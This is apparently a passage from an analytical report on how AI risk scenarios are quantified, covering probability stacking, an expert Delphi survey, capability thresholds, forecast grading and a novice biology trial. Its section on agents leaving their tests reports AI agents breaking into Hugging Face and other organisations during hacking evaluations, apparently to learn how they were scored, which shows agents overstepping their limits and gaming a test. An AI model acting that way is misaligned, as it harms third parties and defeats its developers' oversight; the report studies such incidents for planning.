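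*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks each scenario into parts that experts can estimate. For a cyberattack, it multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does. Experts first estimate these numbers for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then estimate how the numbers would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular test problem, such as a hacking exercise. They give each estimate as a range, and a computer simulation combines the ranges.

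To check whether reviewers would notice bad numbers, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one expert in a field with many past attacks for comparison.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, think that precise probabilities are unrealistic for events without precedent, so they have assessors choose broad bands, such as ones spanning a factor of ten. They suggest estimating the likelihood of a harmful scenario by multiplying the chances that a capability exists, that someone then misuses it and that harm follows. If each chance had a tenfold band, an assessor who took the top of every band would get a result about 32 times as high as an assessor who took the logarithmic midpoints.

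### An attack in four steps

Suppose a criminal group has to succeed at four independent steps to black out a city. For each step, experts' median estimate of the chance of success is 20%, and their 95th percentile is 50%. A cautious analyst multiplies the four high values:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

Multiplying the medians gives only 0.16%, and the true 95th percentile is between that and the analyst's figure. Each step's 95th percentile is 2.5 times its median. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, the rule for stacked inputs raises this ratio to the power √4, or 2, so the 95th percentile for the whole attack is 0.16% × 2.5², or about 1%. The analyst's figure is six times that, and the chance that the true probability exceeds it is only about 1 in 2,000.

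Independence may be a worse assumption for AI than for influenza. Much of the uncertainty could be about how capable a model is, and a model that is surprisingly good at one step will probably be good at the others. If the estimates for each pair of steps have a correlation of 0.5, the 95th percentile is about 2.9%. If the estimates always rise and fall together, it is 6.25%, and the cautious analyst's estimate is correct.

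The same multiplication can make an attack look far too unlikely. The 20% for each step might be an average over very different groups. Suppose one group in ten is expert and succeeds at each step 90% of the time, while the others succeed about 12% of the time. The average for each step is still 20%, but the average chance of completing all four is 6.6%, about 40 times the result of multiplying the four 20% figures together. Most of the groups that get past the first two steps are experts, so they are likely to complete the last two as well. Murray and colleagues deal with this by asking for the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded.

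Attackers may also have several ways to complete a step. If each step has three independent ways, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, and the chance of completing all four steps is 5.7%. An analyst who thought of only one way per step would estimate the chance of completing all four at 0.16%. Murray and colleagues include alternative routes, but for simplicity they assume that no attack succeeds by a route they left out. They also expect their method to underestimate the total risk if a few attacks do enormous damage.

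Splitting a scenario into finer steps helps experts think about each one, but it also leaves out possibilities. An expert who judges whether a hostile government could get into a network will draw on everything they know about such attacks. If the analyst instead asks five narrow questions about one method, the calculation omits the others. Adding steps also quickly lowers the combined probability. Twenty steps that are each 80% likely have about a 1% chance of all happening, and a reader may accept that 1% because each 80% seems reasonable.

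Ignoring correlation between alternative routes, by contrast, makes the attack look too likely. If two routes each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 36% if they are independent, but only 20% if the same defence would stop both.

The arithmetic shows the effect each of these mistakes would have, but not how often AI scenarios contain them. Murray and colleagues avoid stacking by simulating the inputs together, and most of the simplifications they acknowledge lower their estimates.

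### Estimates with and without mitigation

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference experts think a response to AI's risks would make. Between September and November 2025, they ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study included 272 experts from 37 countries, 79% of whom completed all three rounds.

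The study covered 24 kinds of risk. Experts rated only those they knew about, so 34 to 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or equally grave damage to something like democracy.

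They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continued their existing practices but added no measures aimed at AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they made practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average chance of a catastrophe for five of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
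| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, only five remained above 10%, though all 24 were still at 5% or more. For the risks in the table, the estimates without mitigations are 1.6 to 2.4 times as high as those with them.

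This factor measures what the experts believed, not what mitigations would achieve. The researchers described the mitigations only briefly because they feared a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would influence the answers. The experts may therefore have imagined very different policies.

The business-as-usual scenario is also less extreme than the unmitigated influenza scenario, because existing practices continue. But it assumes that nobody does anything new about AI for five years, which is already false. California's AI safety law took effect in January 2026, and the European Union's rules on reporting serious AI incidents have applied since August. Anyone who quotes the business-as-usual figures as a forecast assumes that such laws make no difference.

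Combining the 18 risks as if they were independent would also be a mistake, because the categories overlap. An AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If each risk had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the same few events would cause most of the catastrophes, that chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer one.

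The study's definition of catastrophe can also make the experts' expectations seem worse than they were. In 2009, British transport planners used a value of £1.6 million per death. At that rate, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of £1.6 trillion, more than ten times the study's financial threshold. An expert who expected a very expensive cyberattack with few deaths could correctly call it catastrophic, but a reader who remembers only "more than 1 million deaths" will think the experts expected something much worse. The researchers acknowledge that their thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent.

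### When a developer can't rule a danger out

Developers often have to decide whether to restrict a model before they know how dangerous it is. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks online, as High for biological and chemical risks. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it took the same precaution for cyber risks with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

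This can be justified when one mistake does much more harm than the other. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards does 19 times as much harm as putting needless safeguards on a harmless one. By the same reasoning as the newsvendor rule, the developer should add safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. If it adds them to ten models that each have a 10% chance of being dangerous, about nine will turn out to be harmless, but adding safeguards will still have been the right decision for all ten.

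Such a designation is misleading when other people treat it as a finding. A scenario writer who reads that a model is High for biological risks may assume that it can help a novice make a weapon. If the developer thought the chance was 10%, that assumption raises it to 100%. The writer may then add cautious assumptions about how many people would try and how many would succeed, without noticing that the designation already included a safety margin.

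The phrase "cannot rule out" also doesn't specify a probability. A developer that has tested a model for months and one that has hardly tested it may both be unable to rule out a danger. Unless they publish probabilities, outsiders can't tell whether the first is too cautious or the second too careless.

Thresholds can also understate danger. Mengesha and colleagues report that thresholds differ substantially between developers, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Murray and colleagues add that thresholds measure what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. A model might stay below every threshold and still be dangerous because millions of people use it, or because abilities that are harmless separately become dangerous together.

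### Little evidence and worried authors

AI planners have so few past events to learn from that they have to rely on judgement even more than influenza planners do. If AI had the same chance of causing a catastrophe every year, four years without one would rule out only annual chances above about 53%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even that conclusion is too strong, because the models keep changing. Carpenter and colleagues think a more basic problem is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong, let alone assign probabilities to it.

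The historical record is more useful for some dangers than for others. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on how common they can be, and that there is plenty of data on cybercrime. In the Delphi study, experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophes are, and the researchers single out the risks that have no historical rates for comparison.

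When evidence is scarce, estimates depend more on who makes them. Many people study AI risk because they worry about it. Suppose that out of 1,000 AI researchers, 100 think the chance of catastrophe is 20% and 900 think it is 1%. The average is 2.9%. If half of the worried researchers answer a survey but only one in twenty of the others do, the average answer is 11%, even though everyone answered honestly.

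This effect could have influenced the Delphi study. Its experts joined through invitations, recommendations from colleagues, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey. Experts rated only the risks in their own field. Saeri and colleagues say that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than other experts, and may be especially concerned about their own specialities, but the study did not measure either effect.

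They do compare their results with forecasting tournaments, in which the estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. These figures are far lower than theirs, but one of the tournaments defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, so the gap partly reflects the definition. Better evidence comes from research in which specialists and people with a record of accurate forecasting answered the same questions. The specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes, but the cause of this difference is uncertain. Specialists may be more worried because worried people choose the field, or because they have studied the evidence and found it worrying. In the second case, adding the opinions of people who know less would make the estimate worse.

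To save time, Murray and colleagues had AI models role-play as cybersecurity experts and estimate how much AI would help attackers. For a system that had mastered one set of hacking exercises, the models' estimates were substantially lower than the human experts'. This difference was measured for only one scenario, and it doesn't show which group was right.

Incentives are harder to measure. Developers can gain by playing down danger, because safeguards cost money and delay releases. A company that holds back bears the full cost but shares the benefit with everyone. The experts in the Delphi study named the race between developers as one cause of the most severe risks. But developers can also gain by making their products sound powerful. An investor who hears that a model could bring down a power grid may conclude that it could do a lot of profitable work. Companies with large safety teams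 might also welcome strict rules that smaller rivals would struggle to follow. These motives are inferred from who would benefit, as were those of the pandemic modellers.

The private exercises that Axios reported combine planning with efforts to influence legislation. According to Ya Libnan, the companies know that regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a first catastrophe. Much of the planning consists of educating members of Congress. A scenario written for that purpose might exaggerate the danger to win attention, or play down the developer's part in causing it.

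Institutes that study AI risk have a simpler incentive to exaggerate, since people will pay more for research on a danger that looks serious. But they don't always publish alarming results. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. The teams that used an AI model did not produce noticeably better plans. RAND published this result even though it studies such threats, which is weak evidence against the idea that institutes always exaggerate. The exercise did not test later models, which might have given the teams more help.

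## Whether AI scenarios have been too pessimistic so far, and what a bias would do

AI hasn't caused a catastrophe yet, so nobody can compare a severe AI scenario with the disaster it describes. But people can check what most of these scenarios assume about how fast AI models gain abilities and how much harm follows. A scenario can be right about one and wrong about the other. Planners need time to build defences, so a scenario is too pessimistic if it overestimates the speed of AI progress and too optimistic if it underestimates it.

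### The pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes in detail how AI might take over programming and then advance to superintelligence during 2027. Its stated goal was "predictive accuracy", so it was meant as a forecast, not a worst case. Many readers took the date too literally. A note added later explains that 2027 was the single year the authors thought most likely, and that their median estimates were later. Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that specific claims are less likely to be true than vague ones, so the story is only as plausible as its level of detail allows.

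AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction, it calculated the actual pace of progress as a fraction of the predicted pace. Averaged across categories of prediction, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. A plain average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, and the graders didn't want one topic to dominate.

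The results varied widely. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It actually rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. The graders thought most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

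They repeated the exercise in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, settled on about 75%. At that pace, a year of the scenario's progress would take 16 months. The graders had dropped some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had fallen far short, so the rise from 65% to 75% doesn't show that AI sped up. They also recorded some clear misses. For instance, the scenario had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects, which apparently hadn't happened.

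The authors graded their own predictions and chose which measures to count. But they had published the predictions in advance, and the grades they gave themselves were not flattering.

In November 2026, evidence suggested that the scenario had been too slow on one measure. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, had spent 11 weeks studying how AI was affecting research at Anthropic. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the increase to AI itself.

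Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's best guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. They estimate that this is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model.

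This doesn't invalidate the August grade, because the November estimate covers one measure at one company, while the grade covered many measures across the industry. Outsiders also can't properly check the November estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster.

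### What other forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, found an error in the opposite direction from AI 2027's early one. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked its panel how well the best AI model would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

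A reader pointed out beneath the post that the test set behind this five-year gap had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a score of 14% would have meant solving about two. But the institute's conclusion doesn't depend on this one test. In an earlier paper, it found that experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

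Other groups have overestimated progress. Respondents to a survey about 2025 predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified that were too high, although they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| AI 2027, leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
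| 2025 survey, SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| Median expert, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% | at least 33% |

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also reports that forecasters overshot, but its author doubted that this should change their views much. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy examined an earlier forecasting tournament and found no evidence of bias in either direction across all the questions on AI progress. So these records don't show that people who predict AI's abilities usually expect too much or too little. A planner who lowered every forecast because early progress was slower than AI 2027 predicted would have made the expert panel's error worse, since the panel's forecasts were already too low.

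### Novices in a biology laboratory

Predictions about AI's harms are harder to score than predictions about its abilities, partly because many of them are vague. AI 2027 predicted that by late 2025 a leading model could offer "substantial help" to terrorists designing biological weapons. Its authors graded this as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their models' official risk levels. But OpenAI had raised its level only as a precaution, so its decision is weak support for the prediction.

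Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such help directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly chose 77 to have access to the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the judges didn't know who had used AI.

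Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few people succeeded, the trial can't rule out that AI more than doubles a novice's chance of finishing or cuts it by three quarters.

Before the results came out, experts and superforecasters predicted that 27% of novices would succeed with AI and 12% without it. They greatly overestimated both rates. It is less clear that they overestimated the effect of AI, because the ratio of their predictions, 2.25, lies inside the trial's interval.

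A larger share of the AI group than of the other group did reach each intermediate step that the researchers tracked, except for one of the 22. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by an estimated factor of 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not notice when a model is wrong, and that watching someone do a procedure may teach it better than reading instructions.

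Judging by Hong and colleagues' trial, a scenario writer who assumed in 2025 that AI had turned novices into competent virologists was probably too pessimistic. A real attempt would be harder than the trial, which left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But the trial is much weaker evidence about current models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst-case risk from the most advanced models.

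### Agents that left their tests

AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, caused harm outside the laboratory in 2026. In July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

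These incidents were far smaller than the catastrophes that experts considered in the Delphi study, but they happened without any criminal or hostile government, while the developers were trying to measure the danger. Scenario writers could also easily assume that a developer would notice an escape within minutes, which would have been too optimistic in this case. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach on 16 July.

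Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases, because developers don't publish how many such tests they run. The incidents also don't contradict the biology trial, because breaking into a computer requires no manual skill, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to turn the model's instructions into physical work. A single verdict on whether AI scenarios exaggerate harm would therefore hide a difference between kinds of harm.

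Assessments of the same models can also differ depending on what they measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning of that risk. If so, Anthropic was right about the harm but too optimistic about the pace of progress.

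### If the scenarios are too pessimistic

Exaggerating a scenario can divert money from more ordinary emergencies. Suppose a government has £100 million to spend on two kinds of AI emergency. Moderate incidents happen 20 times a year and cost £10 million each. An extreme event costs £500 billion and has a 1 in 2,500 chance of happening each year. Each kind has an expected loss of £200 million a year. If every £25 million spent on one kind halves its expected loss, an even split is best and reduces the total expected loss from £400 million to £100 million a year.

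Now suppose a vivid scenario convinces ministers that the extreme event is ten times as likely as it is. They will spend about £92 million on it and only £8 million on moderate incidents. The true expected loss is then £174 million a year, and £158 million of that comes from moderate incidents.

Some measures are useful only in the extreme case. A government that expects a model to escape human control might acquire the power to shut down data centres at short notice. Using that power in a smaller incident could do more damage than the incident, because hospitals and banks may depend on services in those data centres. Better backups and faster security repairs would help in both cases, but an official who plans only for the escape may not think of them.

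A scenario's authors can also lose credibility when its date passes without the predicted event. If they give 2027 a 25% chance and every other year less, 2027 is their most likely year, but by their own estimate there is a 75% chance that it's wrong. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in November 2026 of a potential takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months. If no such takeover happens by the end of 2027, people may ignore a later warning with better evidence.

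People who favour severe scenarios can reply that some harm is irreversible. Nobody could recover from human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI the way a country can rebuild and learn after a cyberattack. In the budget example, ministers who underestimated the probability of the extreme event tenfold would also cause an expected loss of £174 million, so the two errors look equally bad. But underestimating it is worse if the event removes any chance of recovery.

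Irreversibility also strengthens the case for delay. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to do something that can't be undone. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model so that anyone can download it, and there is a 2% chance that this will lead to £100 billion of harm. The expected harm is £2 billion. If six months of testing would reveal the danger and cost £500 million in delayed benefits, the developer should test first. But if the developer could withdraw the model after only 1% of the harm had occurred, the expected harm would be £20 million, even with the same 2% chance of danger, and the delay would no longer be worth its cost.

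This is a good argument for extra caution about irreversible steps. It doesn't justify exaggerating the probability of a bad outcome, because the calculation already includes the outcome's severity, and inflating the probability would count that severity twice. Precautions can also be hard to reverse. An agency given permanent control over a country's most powerful computers might not give it up after the danger has passed.

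### If the scenarios are too optimistic

Planners who underestimate the pace of AI progress may finish their defences too late. Suppose they expect a dangerous ability to arrive in two years and need 18 months to prepare. If progress runs at 1.9 times the expected rate, the ability arrives in less than 13 months, and the defences are more than five months late. Extra money may not help much then, because training staff and replacing old software take time.

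A mild scenario can also leave out the danger that actually occurs. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that in early December 2026 three US agencies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to new kinds of encryption after recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. He warned that AI would gain abilities people had not considered, so anyone who planned around a fixed list would be unprepared. The details were still unclear when he wrote, but moving to new encryption takes a long time, and an organisation that had left it out of its plans would have to start from nothing.

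The most developed defence of milder planning comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take much longer to adopt a technology than researchers take to improve it. That gives people time to notice problems and respond. Since nobody can predict which dangers will appear, they want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it whatever its cause. They oppose drastic measures such as restricting powerful AI to a few developers, because these concentrate power and leave society more fragile if a developer's controls fail.

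If they are right, an error in the scenario matters less, because a resilient society can cope with emergencies that no one described. The biology trial supports part of their case, since models that did well on written tests barely helped novices finish the work. The choice of defences also supports it, since regular security fixes and screening of orders for synthetic DNA would be useful whether or not an attacker had AI.

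The agent incidents are harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain away, because slow adoption doesn't protect against a model that does damage while its developer is still testing it. The speed-up that METR measured also came from unreleased models used inside one company. Resilience also depends on learning from early failures, so those failures have to be small. Whether they will be is largely what Narayanan and Kapoor and people who plan for the worst disagree about. Moderate scenarios and general defences should work well if AI disasters grow gradually from incidents like the one at Hugging Face, but they won't be enough if the first serious failure could be final.

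Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility but not the baseline. He writes that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence will arrive later than 2027, and also bad if it assumes everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if it takes longer.

### Checks for someone writing an AI scenario

Authors can begin by giving two probabilities. For a scenario in which an AI-driven cyberattack stops card payments for ten days, they might put the chance of any attack on payments in the next five years at 10%, and the exceedance probability at 5%. For AI, these numbers will be rough judgements, but even a wide range gives a planner more information than the word "plausible". The authors could give a range such as one in ten to one in fifty, and say whose judgement it is.

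They can also write a moderate version alongside the severe one. If the scenario is an agent escape, the agents might enter one company's systems and stay undetected for a week in the moderate version, and keep operating after the developer tries to shut them down in the severe one. Officials could first fund measures that help in both. Measures that help only in the severe version would need a separate justification that includes the harm they could do in the moderate one.

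Each important assumption needs a date and a measure so that someone can score it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic some credit for predicting very powerful AI by early 2027, which Redwood thought about 6% likely. But Redwood wished Anthropic had been more precise and had also predicted what would happen along the way. Such predictions matter for planners because they can be proved wrong while there is still time to change the plan.

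Suppose a scenario includes 20 assumptions, each with a range judged 90% likely to contain the true value. About two should be wrong. If the assumptions are independent, the chance of five or more errors is only about 4%, so five would suggest overconfidence. The direction of the errors would show whether the assumptions were too pessimistic or too optimistic. In practice the assumptions will be related, as the seven predictions about computing power in AI 2027 were, and a few errors with a common cause would be weaker evidence.

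Scenario writers should fix the list of measures before they know the results, and let someone else do the scoring. They should also record separately whether an event happened and whether it happened on time. In 2023 the State of AI Report, an annual review, predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. It marked the prediction wrong a year later, but the prediction came true after that. A strict deadline is fair to a forecaster, but a planner who discarded the assumption when it was marked wrong would have been unprepared.

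Some assumptions can't be scored. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that benchmarks and revenue can be graded, but a claim that a model is "aligned" (that it reliably pursues the goals its developers intended) can't be graded until something goes wrong. An author could at least replace that claim with something observable, such as how often a model goes outside the limits set for it in a test.

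Finally, planners can state in the scenario what evidence would lead them to do more or less. A government might add controls on laboratory supplies if a trial showed that current AI models doubled a novice's odds of completing the core tasks. The trial would have to be large enough to detect a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculated that theirs had only about a 36% chance of detecting one, so a government relying on a trial of that size would usually miss it. If the evidence depends on a developer's private data, outside evaluators would need access to the data and permission to announce that the threshold had been reached, even if they couldn't publish the details.

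Triggers for scaling down precautions need more support than triggers for scaling them up, because an official who relaxes a precaution takes the blame if the danger returns. Governments could make each emergency measure expire on a set date unless someone produces new evidence for keeping it.
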